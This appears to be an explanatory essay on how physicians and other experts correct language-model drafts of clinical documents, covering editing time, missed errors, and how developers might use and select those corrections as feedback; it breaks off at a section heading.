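# Who should write corrections when models draft expert reports

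## Drafts, corrections and the people who write them

Language models now draft many documents that a professional has to sign, such as clinic visit notes, replies to patients and hospital discharge summaries. The professional reads the draft, changes what seems wrong and takes responsibility for the result. Those changes can also go back to the company that built the model and show it where the model fails.

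In an invented case, a man of 71 is going home after a week in hospital with heart failure. A model drafts his discharge summary from his chart. His physician has four more patients to send home before noon. In the draft, she changes his furosemide (a drug that drains excess fluid) from 40 mg twice daily to once daily, because she lowered the dose at the bedside an hour ago and has not yet entered it in the chart. She deletes the sentence "A physiotherapist assessed his walking and found it safe", because no physiotherapist came. She signs the summary without noticing that it leaves out a small nodule on his chest scan, which the radiologist wanted to check again in three months.

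The draft is the text as the model produced it. Each change the physician made is a correction, or edit, and whoever writes corrections is the corrector. The physician is also the signing expert, the professional who answers for the finished document. One person often holds both roles, but they can be separate people. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the draft from the final text. For this summary, the edit distance is 10 words, made up of one substitution ("once" for "twice") and nine deletions, and the missing nodule does not add to it.

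Anchoring or automation bias might explain the miss. Anchoring means that a judgement stays close to the first answer a person sees. For a corrector that answer is the draft, so the physician works through the topics on the page, and the nodule is not among them. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or what it leaves out, without checking for oneself. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes it as a tendency to trust polished AI text and overlook its mistakes. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and haste would leave the same gap in the summary.

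*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts of real notes, which found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. The omissions are harder to interpret. Of 36 notes that physicians wrote by hand for the same cases, 21 left out the same item as the draft, so perhaps those items did not matter much.

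### Where the practice came from and where it is in use

Translators were correcting machine output, work they call post-editing, long before a model could draft a clinical note. In medicine, the work began with dictation, where software turned a physician's speech into text and someone checked it. The usual score for such software is the word error rate. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines it by counting wrong, missing and added words against a reference transcript, which makes it the edit distance divided by the length of the reference. According to the same paper, human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

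The current form, ambient documentation, adds a step. Software records the visit and transcribes it, a language model condenses the transcript into a note, and the clinician reviews the note before it enters the record. O'Kane and colleagues point out that a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said, while a note requires judgement about what to keep. The corrector can no longer compare the note with the speech sentence by sentence, and has to notice what is missing.

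Hospitals have been quick to adopt AI that drafts clinical documents. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 US hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. It found ambient documentation in 73% of hospitals, model-written patient messages in 42% and model-written discharge summaries in 34%. A hospital can count as a user when only some of its doctors have switched the tool on, so figures for individual physicians are lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients, up from 9% in 2024.

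Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of those replies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. They report that clinicians in live pilots made little use of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. Models also draft radiology reports, but the hospital survey has no figure for how many hospitals use them this way. The 55% of hospitals that use AI to help interpret images may include many whose tools write no text.

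Nearly all measurements of how experts correct drafts come from medicine. Lawyers and engineers also edit model drafts, but applying clinical results to them is extrapolation.

### One correction, two jobs

The physician's edits repaired one summary. If the developer collects them, they also become an oversight signal, meaning information about a model's faults that someone uses to monitor or train it. These two uses require different edits, because a busy physician needs only an acceptable note, while the developer needs every fault marked and nothing else.

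*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians' edits as revealing the gap between what the model produced and what a clinician "would accept". Acceptance is a lower standard than correctness. A physician may leave a clumsy or vague paragraph unchanged because rewriting it would help nobody in her clinic that day.

Other edits don't correct a fault in the model. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at one California health system for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Seventeen spoke of protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 of billing codes, legal exposure and evidence, and 26 of professional style and length. (The interviewers had shown them sample edits of several kinds, so the counts show which motives exist, not how often each one drives an edit.) One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion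 for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient did have lupus. Another said drafts needed shortening because "we're pressed for time." A developer who sees the lupus edit will probably record it as the clinician correcting an overconfident diagnosis by the model, and it may be, but the model may also have written down exactly what the clinician said.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) counter in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that people who edit a draft for their own use have a stake in getting it right, so a developer can assume the edits are reasonably good. This seems fair for an email, since the sender judges what it should be. A discharge summary is different because the people who depend on it are the patient and the next doctor. Legal responsibility gives the signing expert only part of the stake these readers have, and it also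 leads to edits like the one about lupus.

A low edit count is poor evidence of a draft's quality. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared summaries for 100 hospital admissions. Physicians who revised them toward a quality standard changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians. The paper presents this difference as a sign that the model's summaries were better. Yet senior physicians who reviewed the same material flagged more inaccuracies in the model's drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Both findings can be true, because people tend to rewrite little of a fluent paragraph, even when it contains a wrong fact.

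### What an edited draft leaves on record

Misra and colleagues represent each edited draft as a triple (x, y, y′), where x is all the context available to the model, y is the model's draft and y′ is the final text. In the invented case, x is the patient's chart, y is the summary that mentions the physiotherapist, and y′ is the summary the physician signed.

They treat the final text as a draw from an unknown distribution q(y′ | x, y), so what the corrector writes depends on the draft as well as on the patient. Anchoring is one reason the draft matters. If the model had mentioned the nodule but omitted the furosemide, the same physician might have signed a different summary that morning.

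From the triple they compute a cost, c = Δ(y, y′), where Δ is an edit distance. When the user changes nothing, y′ equals y and the cost is zero. An untouched draft therefore gets the same score as a perfect one, whether the physician checked every line against the chart or signed without reading. Their proofs also assume that the user has a nonzero chance of producing the best possible text from any draft. This assumption is mild for matters of style but strong for an omission the corrector never thinks of.

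The triple doesn't record reasons either, and one number per document hides what changed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* criticizes automated text-similarity scores in general for hiding this. Jeong and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting each pair of texts into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each serve a single intention of the corrector. They then check whether each clinical edit is grounded, meaning that information the model was also given supports it.

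The invented summary contains two atomic edits. Deleting the physiotherapist is grounded, because nothing in the chart supports the visit. Changing the dose is ungrounded, because the chart still had the old dose. The new dose is right for the patient, but teaching it to the model is useless or harmful, since the model could not have found it in the chart. Jeong and colleagues studied notes that a commercial product had drafted for 30,000 visits, and estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit.

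### Corrections beside other kinds of feedback

Developers have other ways to learn what people think of a model's output, and most of them ask less of the person.

| Feedback | What it reveals | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of one draft | How good the draft seemed overall, but not where it fails | Little time, though people find it hard to score consistently |
| Choice between two drafts | Which is better, but not by how much or why | Reading both |
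| Written comment | Where the fault lies and why it matters | Roughly three times as long as a choice |
| Correction | Where the text changed and what replaced it, but not why | Reading, checking and rewriting, with skill in the subject |
| Answer written from scratch | What the expert would include without a prompt | Writing the whole document |

Models trained on human feedback most often learn from choices between two answers. These choices are quick to make, but they don't record how much better one answer is than the other. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example. Suppose an evaluator always values an answer of type A at 1. The evaluator values an answer of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merit in the other 60% and values it at 0. The evaluator picks A 60% of the time, although B's average value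 is 4. A numerical rating would record the size of the difference, but it takes more mental effort than a comparison, and different people use the scale differently. The same paper describes corrections as relatively high in effort and dependent on the evaluator's skill.

Written comments give more detail than choices. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that comments take labellers about three times as long as choices, which it considers a small amount of extra time for the detail they provide.

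The main attraction of corrections is that people have to make them anyway, so the effort matters less. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used a model to help write 7,545 notes. They filled in the quality survey for 356 of those notes, or 4.7%. Edits need no survey, because physicians make them to finish the note and software can compare the two texts afterwards. The developer gets the edits at no extra cost, but they take up physicians' time. In simulations cited by O'Kane and colleagues, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note.

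A person who corrects a draft also claims less than one who writes an answer from scratch. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) calls the from-scratch answer a demonstration and defines it as a reference for the best behaviour, given without starting from any particular output of the model. A correction only has to improve on the output in front of the person. By signing the summary, the physician vouches only that it is better than the draft. For this reason, *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) classifies editing as a special case of comparison in which the person writes one of the two texts. A developer can interpret the triple in more than one way, though, taking y′ as a text to imitate, as a text preferred to y, or as the source of a score.

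*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that corrections can teach less than free comparisons can. It treats each piece of feedback as ruling out some of the scoring rules a person might have in mind. A correction compares two behaviours only when both begin from the same starting point, while free comparisons can rank any two behaviours and so leave strictly fewer scoring rules possible. The proof concerns the full set of answers a person could ever give, rather than the limited number someone can supply in practice. For documents, the same starting point would mean the same patient. Ranking one patient's summary against another's would seldom make sense, so the loss from using only corrections is probably smaller than the theorem suggests.

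### Who could write them

The expert who signs the report is the default choice to write corrections, because they have met the patient and have to read the document anyway. The objections are that experts are short of time and that the developer cannot see their private reasons for editing.

An independent specialist has no patients waiting and can be explicitly asked to mark every fault, but this work costs money. Jeong and colleagues had nurse practitioners with hospital experience judge 25 single edits, with three people judging each edit. The 75 judgements took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. The specialist also doesn't know what the signing expert learned at the bedside but didn't write down.

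A trained worker from another profession may be able to do much of the checking. Dictation services relied on such workers, and O'Kane and colleagues describe a service in which human scribes review ambient drafts. A scribe can compare a note with a recording without being able to judge the treatment.

Models can write corrections too. Jeong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to simulate clinician edits, and the nurse practitioners found all 25 edits in their sample reasonable. However, the model was working from a summary that a clinician had already written, which a model correcting a fresh draft does not have.

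A draft can also have more than one corrector. In the invented case, a model or a scribe with access to the chart could have found the nodule, but only the physician knew about the dose.

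## What correcting a draft costs and which drafts to send to an expert

A draft saves an expert time only when checking and repairing it takes less time than writing the document from scratch. Let W be the time the expert needs to write the document, C the time to read and check a draft, p the share of drafts the expert changes, and R the extra time a change takes. Editing saves time when

C + pR < W

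The expert spends C on every draft, including the perfect ones, so better drafts reduce pR but may leave C unchanged. For the discharge summary in the invented case, C could be large. To be sure that the summary left nothing out, the physician would have to reread a week of chart entries, which is much of the work of writing the summary herself. She saved time that morning partly by not rereading them.

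The rule counts only the expert's time before signing. Some errors get past the expert, and somebody pays for them later. Let m be the number of additional errors per document that reach a reader because the expert edited a draft instead of writing, and let L be the average cost of one such error, expressed in minutes. Editing is worthwhile when

C + pR + mL < W

The value of m can be negative, since experts make mistakes in their own writing too. L is awkward to measure because it covers anything from a phone call about a wrong appointment time to the harm from an overlooked nodule, which few people would want to express in minutes.

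### Nine ophthalmologists and 144 questions

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, measured most of these quantities in one experiment. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three of them answered each question, each using a different method. One wrote an answer from scratch, one edited a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one told the model how to revise its draft.

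| | Writing | Direct editing | Editing by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Share of drafts changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Time when the doctor left it alone (derived) | – | 21.0 s | 25.1 s |
| Answers rated harmful, out of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The derived row is calculated from the three rows above it. Direct editing took an average of 27.9 seconds per draft. The 23.6% of drafts that doctors changed averaged 50.2 seconds, and the other 76.4% averaged an unknown time u. Solving 0.236 × 50.2 + 0.764 × u = 27.9 gives u ≈ 21.0 seconds. If checking takes as long on the drafts that doctors change, then C is 21.0 seconds and R is the remaining 29.2 seconds.

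A changed draft took almost as long as an answer written from nothing, 50.2 seconds against 52.0, and the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all the saving therefore came from drafts that the doctors left alone. There were 110 of these, each about 31 seconds quicker than writing, and they account for 98% of the time saved. (This assumes that the questions behind them would have taken an average time to answer by hand. They may have been the easy ones.)

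So it matters whether those 110 drafts should have gone out unchanged. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Others admitted to skipping small changes to match local practice when a draft seemed good enough. The timings don't show how much of the 31 seconds came from good drafts and how much from lower standards.

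Two doctors from another group rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without being told how their colleague had produced it. Edited answers of both kinds scored higher than written ones on all three measures, so m may well have been negative here. But written answers averaged 90 characters and directly edited ones 335, so length gave the raters a strong hint about the source, and the blinding was probably weak. An answer of 90 characters also has little room to be complete.

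A small rise in missed errors would reverse the result. Direct editing saved 24.1 seconds per answer. If a missed error takes 30 minutes of staff time to fix, one extra missed error in every 75 answers cancels the saving.

Editing by instruction saved much less time. When the doctors wanted a change, instructing the model took them significantly longer than writing the answer themselves. They gave 134 instructions for 51 answers, and two answers needed seven rounds each. In five cases the model did something the doctor didn't intend, once deleting the second sentence when asked to remove the third. With C at 25.1 seconds and R at 60.2, the method stops saving time once doctors want to change about 45% of drafts.

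Even so, the doctors rated instructing the model the least demanding of the three methods, mentally and physically. The model fitted each addition into the surrounding text, whereas nine of the directly edited answers still had informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar and punctuation when they were finished. Sharma and colleagues attribute some of the slowness to unfamiliarity, and a newer model would probably misread fewer instructions. Instructions are also useful to developers because they record in words what the doctor wanted.

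These figures come from favourable conditions. The questions were general, so the doctors had no patient's chart to consult, and the drafts were only a few lines long. Both keep C small. Doctors who strongly disagreed with a draft usually deleted it and started again, which adds W to C. In the first hospital pilots, clinicians rejected most drafts this way.

### Messages, notes and radiographs in daily use

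Stanford ran one of these pilots in the summer of 2023. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians for five weeks. On average, a clinician started from the draft in 20% of the replies that had one. The time clinicians spent reading, writing and handling messages did not change significantly. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists other pilots in which clinicians used 12% and 17.5% of drafts. In the second, they sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

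The fewer drafts an expert uses, the more time each used draft has to save. Suppose an expert looks at every draft, which takes time C, but uses only a share u of them. Finishing a used draft takes time E, and writing a document from scratch takes W. The average time per document is C + uE + (1 − u)W, which is less than W only when C < u(W − E). At 20% use, a used draft has to save, on average, more than five times as long as it takes to look at a draft. If looking takes ten seconds, a used draft must save more than 50 seconds.

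The San Diego pilot of the same year had consistent results. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 physicians who received none. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before starting a reply. The time from starting a reply to sending it fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance, and replies were 17.9% longer. Before the pilot, physicians assigned to receive drafts immediately took a median of 26 seconds to read a message and 70 seconds to reply, so the changes amount to roughly six more seconds of reading and four fewer of replying.

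Both pilots used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so their low rates of use are a poor guide to current systems. The trade-off between reading and writing time has lasted longer. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians at a non-English-speaking hospital started from the draft in 58% of cases. Clinicians replied faster when they kept the draft's text, but they spent longer reading before acting, and their total time in the inbox stayed about the same. Guo and colleagues likewise found inconsistent time savings across the message studies they reviewed, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

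The time saving is clearer for visit notes. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) studied 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received an AI scribe (ambient documentation software), and compared how the two groups' working time changed over the same months. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation, a drop of about 10%. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. A clinician who has just seen the patient can check much of a note from memory, which may be why the saving is clearer for notes than for messages.

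The 16 minutes are an average over everyone who had access, including people who hardly used the tool. Only 32% are known to have used it in at least half of their visits, and that group saved 27.3 minutes. The tool may suit heavy users best, so a hospital should not expect the same gain from making everyone use it.

Total time in the health record fell by 13.4 minutes, slightly less than documentation time did. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work, including checking documentation for accuracy. If so, part of C falls outside the documentation measure, though the gap between the two figures is small enough to be noise. Clinicians with a scribe also had about half a visit more per week, worth an estimated $167 a month in visit fees. The study did not include the price of the software, which hospitals would need to tell whether the software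 pays for itself.

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) is the largest live study of drafts for images. It compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists completed from a model's draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written earlier. Average time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The saving of 29.4 seconds has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be much smaller or larger. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no detectable change. The drafts were not assigned at random, and radiologists could choose when to open one.

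They changed these drafts heavily, with a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest images and 63 for other parts of the body. Yet the study found no evidence that the time saved differed between the two groups, which suggests that edit distance is a weak guide to how long a correction takes. A radiologist has to examine the image with or without a draft. Much of the work in C is therefore also in W, and the draft mainly replaces dictation.

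Huang and colleagues also checked whether drafts lowered report quality. Radiologists who reviewed 800 of the reports, without knowing which had started as drafts, found no difference in clinical accuracy. Addenda correcting a report were about as rare with drafts (17) as without (16). Addenda cover only the errors that somebody noticed later, so the blind review is better evidence.

An average time saving can hide large differences between people. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026) timed three radiologists. With drafts, one wrote reports 27% faster and another was 9% slower, though the slowdown could be chance, as could the overall saving of 7.8%. The radiologist who gained most was already the fastest of the three, so slow writing does not by itself predict who will benefit.

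Less experienced staff may produce better reports as well as save time. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), junior radiologists who revised a model's drafts wrote reports that scored 4.36 for quality on average, against 4.12 for juniors working alone. A senior radiologist revised both sets before release. The gain is modest, and the audit of emergency discharge notes gives some reason for caution, since the least experienced physician was the only one who left the invented splint in.

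Clinicians also care about mental load, not just time. At Stanford, the 73 who answered surveys before and after the pilot reported that their task load fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 100, while their measured time stayed the same. Hu and colleagues describe another pilot in which 72% of clinicians thought that drafts could reduce their mental load and only 41% thought that drafts could save time in the inbox. A hospital might reasonably pay for that relief. But work also feels lighter when people check less, and a survey can't show whether clinicians were typing less or thinking less about their replies.

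### Estimating edits without timing anyone

Live pilots are slow to run, so researchers have looked for a way to estimate editing work from texts alone. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's draft with a clinician's reply to the same patient message. A second model, trained as a judge, checks whether the content of each sentence in the clinician's reply appears in the draft. Matching content counts as an expected match, which the clinician could keep, while a sentence with no match is one the clinician would have to add. Unmatched text in the draft counts as an expected deletion. The judge agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time.

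Suppose a clinician's reply has five sentences and the draft has ten, two of which match sentences in the reply. The clinician would have to add three sentences and delete eight. Recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers, is 2/5, or 0.40. Precision, the share of the draft worth keeping, is 2/10, or 0.20. The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, 2 × 0.40 × 0.20 / (0.40 + 0.20), which is about 0.27.

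This invented draft is close to the best result in the study. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt listing the themes clinicians cover in good replies, scored 0.26, with a recall of 0.43 and a precision of 0.20. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret these scores as a 25–26% reduction in clinicians' edits.

That percentage does not measure time, because the score gives additions and deletions equal weight, and composing a sentence takes longer than deleting one. In the invented example, a clinician who could delete the eight surplus sentences instantly would save two fifths of the writing, but one who had to read each sentence closely first might save nothing.

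The comparison reply also came from someone who had never seen the draft. A clinician editing the draft would keep many sentences she would not have written herself, as the ophthalmologists did with three quarters of theirs. The method therefore probably overstates how much people would edit, but it avoids the undercount that anchoring causes. This makes it more useful for comparing models than for predicting a clinic's workload.

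One result in the study supports this reading. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that clinicians differ so much that models need to adapt to each one. It is equally plausible that two good replies to the same message often share little content, in which case a low score is weak evidence of whether a draft is fit to send. Clinicians matched each other much better, at 0.62, on broad themes such as reassurance or questions about symptoms.

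Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the university's article about the study, opens by saying that physicians may spend longer editing replies than writing them. But the study did not measure editing time, which the article lists as future work. The article also quotes Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, who guesses that physicians must be editing less than 30% of the content before drafts bring a substantial benefit. By the study's measure, even a colleague's reply would need far more editing than that. It seems more likely that the measure counts many differences a physician would let pass than that drafts of any kind are a bad idea for patient messages.

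### Speed and pay in translation

Plitt and Masselot (2010), in *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing in a Typical Localisation Context*, timed twelve translators at the software company Autodesk. All twelve worked faster when they edited machine output, by 74% on average, though the gain varied widely between individuals. This gain is striking compared with the clinical results, because machine translation was much worse then than it is now. Translation suits editing because the editor can compare the draft with the source text sentence by sentence. An omission therefore leaves a visible gap, which it doesn't in a clinical summary.

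Who benefits from the time saved depends on how the work is paid. Translation agencies commonly pay less per word for post-editing than for translation. At 60% of the full rate, a translator has to work 67% faster to earn the same per hour. Working 74% faster raises hourly earnings by 4%, while working only 20% faster cuts them by 28%. If the discount is fixed in advance, the translator bears the cost of bad drafts.

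A fixed fee per document also rewards a corrector for changing less, because she earns more per hour if she finishes sooner. Fixing the drafts that need the most work therefore earns her the least per hour. Hourly pay removes that pressure but gives her no reason to hurry. Clinicians would face similar pressure if a hospital shortened their appointments because a model now drafts the notes. None of the five health systems in Rotenstein and colleagues' study required clinicians to book more patients in exchange for a scribe, so the study doesn't show how such pressure affects checking.

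### Choosing which drafts to send

The expert who signs a report has to read every draft, but a second reviewer, or a specialist whom a developer pays to write corrections, can read a selection. A developer looking for faults learns most from the drafts that the ophthalmologists changed, even though the ophthalmologists saved time on the ones they left alone.

*Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) formulates this as Edit Discovery Optimization, a problem in which a system must decide which drafts to send to a costly corrector before it knows whether the corrector will change anything. The corrector can be a person, a stronger model, or the same model with more tools or time.

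The system can go wrong by sending a draft that the corrector merely confirms, or by skipping one that the corrector would have changed. Suppose it receives 100 drafts and sends 40, of which the corrector changes 30 and confirms 10. The Type I error is the share of sent drafts that needed no change, here 10/40, or 25%. If the corrector would have changed 6 of the 60 skipped drafts, the Type II error is 6/60, or 10%. (Statisticians normally use these names for rates with different denominators, so the figures are not comparable with ordinary error rates.)

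The aim is to make the Type II error as small as possible while keeping the Type I error below a chosen limit ε and the total cost of review within a budget B. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that the best policy has a simple form. Write η(z) for the probability that the corrector would change draft z, and c(z) for the cost of reviewing it. The system should send the draft when

η(z) > α + β·c(z)

The number α is a minimum probability that applies to every draft. The number β raises that minimum for drafts that take longer to review, and it is zero when the budget is large enough not to be a constraint.

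With α = 0.2 and β = 0.02 per minute, a patient message that takes one minute to review has a threshold of 0.22, so the system sends it if the chance of an edit is 25%. A discharge summary that takes 15 minutes has a threshold of 0.50, so the system skips it if the chance of an edit is 45%. At 18 minutes, the time each judgement took the nurse practitioners in Jeong and colleagues' study, the threshold is 0.56. At 40 minutes the threshold reaches 1, and the system never sends the document.

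This solves the problem as stated, because the budget covers more edits when it goes to short documents. But it may not suit a hospital. The formula counts every edit equally, whether it fixes a comma or a dose, and a missed error is likely to do the most harm in long documents about complicated patients. A hospital could replace the probability of an edit with the expected harm that an edit would prevent, but it would then have to estimate L for each document, and the theorem would no longer apply as it stands.

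In practice nobody knows η, α or β in advance. The algorithm that Mirrokni and colleagues propose, called EDIT, learns them as drafts arrive in batches:

1. A scoring model estimates the probability of an edit for each draft in the batch.
2. The system sets β to the smallest value that keeps the batch within its budget, and sends the drafts whose scores exceed the threshold.
3. The corrector confirms or changes each draft it receives.
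4. The system adjusts α by γ × (share confirmed − ε), where γ is a fixed step size, and never lets α fall below zero.
5. The scoring model learns from the new results, and the next batch arrives.

With γ = 0.1 and a limit of 40% confirmations, if the corrector confirms three of the five drafts in a batch, α rises by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02 and the system becomes slightly more selective. If the corrector confirms fewer than 40% of a batch, α falls and the system becomes less selective.

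Mirrokni and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of drafts, the average Type I error (wasted reviews) over T batches is at most ε + (1 + γ)/(γT). With 250 batches and a step size of 0.1, it can exceed ε by at most 4.4 percentage points. There is no matching guarantee for the Type II error, because the system gets no feedback on the drafts it skips. The bound limits how much of the corrector's time is wasted, but a system could meet it by sending no drafts, in which case the corrector would find no faults.

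Whether the algorithm finds the wrong answers depends on the scoring model. The researchers tested the algorithm on a Llama model's answers to four standard benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. It received answers in batches of ten and could send up to five from each batch for review. The best version scored answers with a small text-encoding model, less than a thousandth the size of the model that wrote them, and a simple classifier that learned from each batch. On all four benchmarks, this version missed fewer wrong answers than a large language model that directly picked which answers to review.

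The test is easier than work in a hospital would be. The researchers made 2,500 draws in batches from a fixed pool, and the mathematics benchmark has only 500 problems, so each problem came up at least five times on average. A classifier that learns as it goes may have benefited from the repetition. The researchers also did not train a model on the edits the system found, so the experiment does not show whether the selected corrections would improve a model.

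### How missed errors mislead the selector

The experiment also used a nearly perfect corrector. An answer counted as needing an edit when it disagreed with the benchmark's reference answer. A person who checked 200 of these labels against the reference answers agreed with 96.5% of them. Physicians correcting drafts have no reference answer, and they often leave errors in.

EDIT treats any draft that the corrector leaves unchanged as correct. It therefore learns to predict the chance that the corrector will notice a fault and decide to fix it. If we ignore corrections of style, this equals the chance that the draft contains an error multiplied by the catch rate, which is the share of errors that a corrector repairs.

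Suppose that 60% of 15-minute discharge summaries contain an error and that correctors catch half of them. The system records edits in 30% of the summaries it sends for review. Because this is below the threshold of 50%, it stops sending them, even though their true error rate is above the threshold. Suppose also that 30% of one-minute messages contain an error, and that correctors catch 90% of these because they are easy to see. The system records edits in 27% of the messages, which is above their threshold of 22%, so it keeps sending them. Review shifts to documents whose errors are easier to see, even though fewer of them contain errors. Once the system stops sending summaries, it receives no new results that could correct the mistake.

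Adjusting α makes this worse. If all five drafts in a batch contain errors and a tired corrector fixes two, the system records three confirmations out of five and raises the threshold, as in the example above, even though it was right to send all five. The less the corrector notices, the fewer drafts the system sends, and its records will make the model seem to need less and less correction.

Edits that don't repair a fault have the opposite effect. If a physician rewrites accurate diagnoses in cautious language for legal protection, the system learns to send her more diagnoses that are already accurate. A developer can limit both distortions by having someone else check a random sample of drafts, including drafts the system didn't send and drafts the corrector confirmed. Mirrokni and colleagues cite related methods that send some cases at random for similar reasons, but EDIT does not, so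 its users would have to add the sample and take it out of the same budget.

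## Why experts leave errors in drafts

An expert may leave an error in a draft because she didn't check that part, because she checked it but deferred to the draft, or because something was missing and nothing on the page reminded her of it. Any of these could explain why the physician overlooked the lung nodule. She might have skimmed the summary. She might have seen the nodule in the scan report and assumed that it couldn't matter much because the draft didn't mention it, or she might not have thought of the scan at all.

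Each of these reasons needs a different remedy. More time helps a physician who skims but does little for one who reads carefully and defers to the draft. A checklist covering every scan would help a physician who forgot one.

Counting the errors that survive doesn't show which of these happened. A researcher can check software logs to see whether the physician opened the scan report. To find out whether the draft persuaded her, the researcher needs to know what similar physicians write about the same patient without a draft. If they leave out the nodule just as often, the draft did no harm. To study omissions, the researcher can give some physicians a draft that describes the nodule wrongly and others a draft that leaves it out. If physicians correct the wrong description more often than they add the missing one, the omission itself is part of the problem. Most experiments so far include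 only one of these comparisons or neither.

### Four flawed replies to patients

The most direct test with patient messages is a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a model's draft reply, and asked them to edit the drafts before sending. Four drafts were seriously flawed. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

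In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the flawed drafts. At least 13 missed each flaw, and between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unchanged. Only five noticed the problem with a child's diagnosis, and one caught all four flaws.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental work and 75% thought they were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one flawed reply, at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe had sent one.

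Physicians who didn't read the drafts can't account for all the misses. For each flawed draft, at least 13 physicians missed the flaw and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited the draft but left the flaw in. Across the four drafts there were about 53 misses, and between 28 and 36 of them were in unedited drafts. Between a third and a half of the misses therefore came from physicians who had read at least enough to want a change, though they may have changed only the greeting.

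All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how often they would have made the same mistakes without them. A busy physician with no draft might also wrongly guess a stomach bug. The patients were also fictitious, so the physicians may have been less careful than they would be at work.

On the other hand, four of the 18 drafts were flawed, a high share that gave the physicians plenty of reason to become suspicious. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, physicians judged that 7.1% of GPT-4's drafts could put a patient at risk if nobody edited them. Biro and colleagues suggest that a run of sound drafts lowers people's guard. If so, physicians could catch an even smaller share of errors in a real inbox, where errors are rarer.

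### What an unedited draft proves

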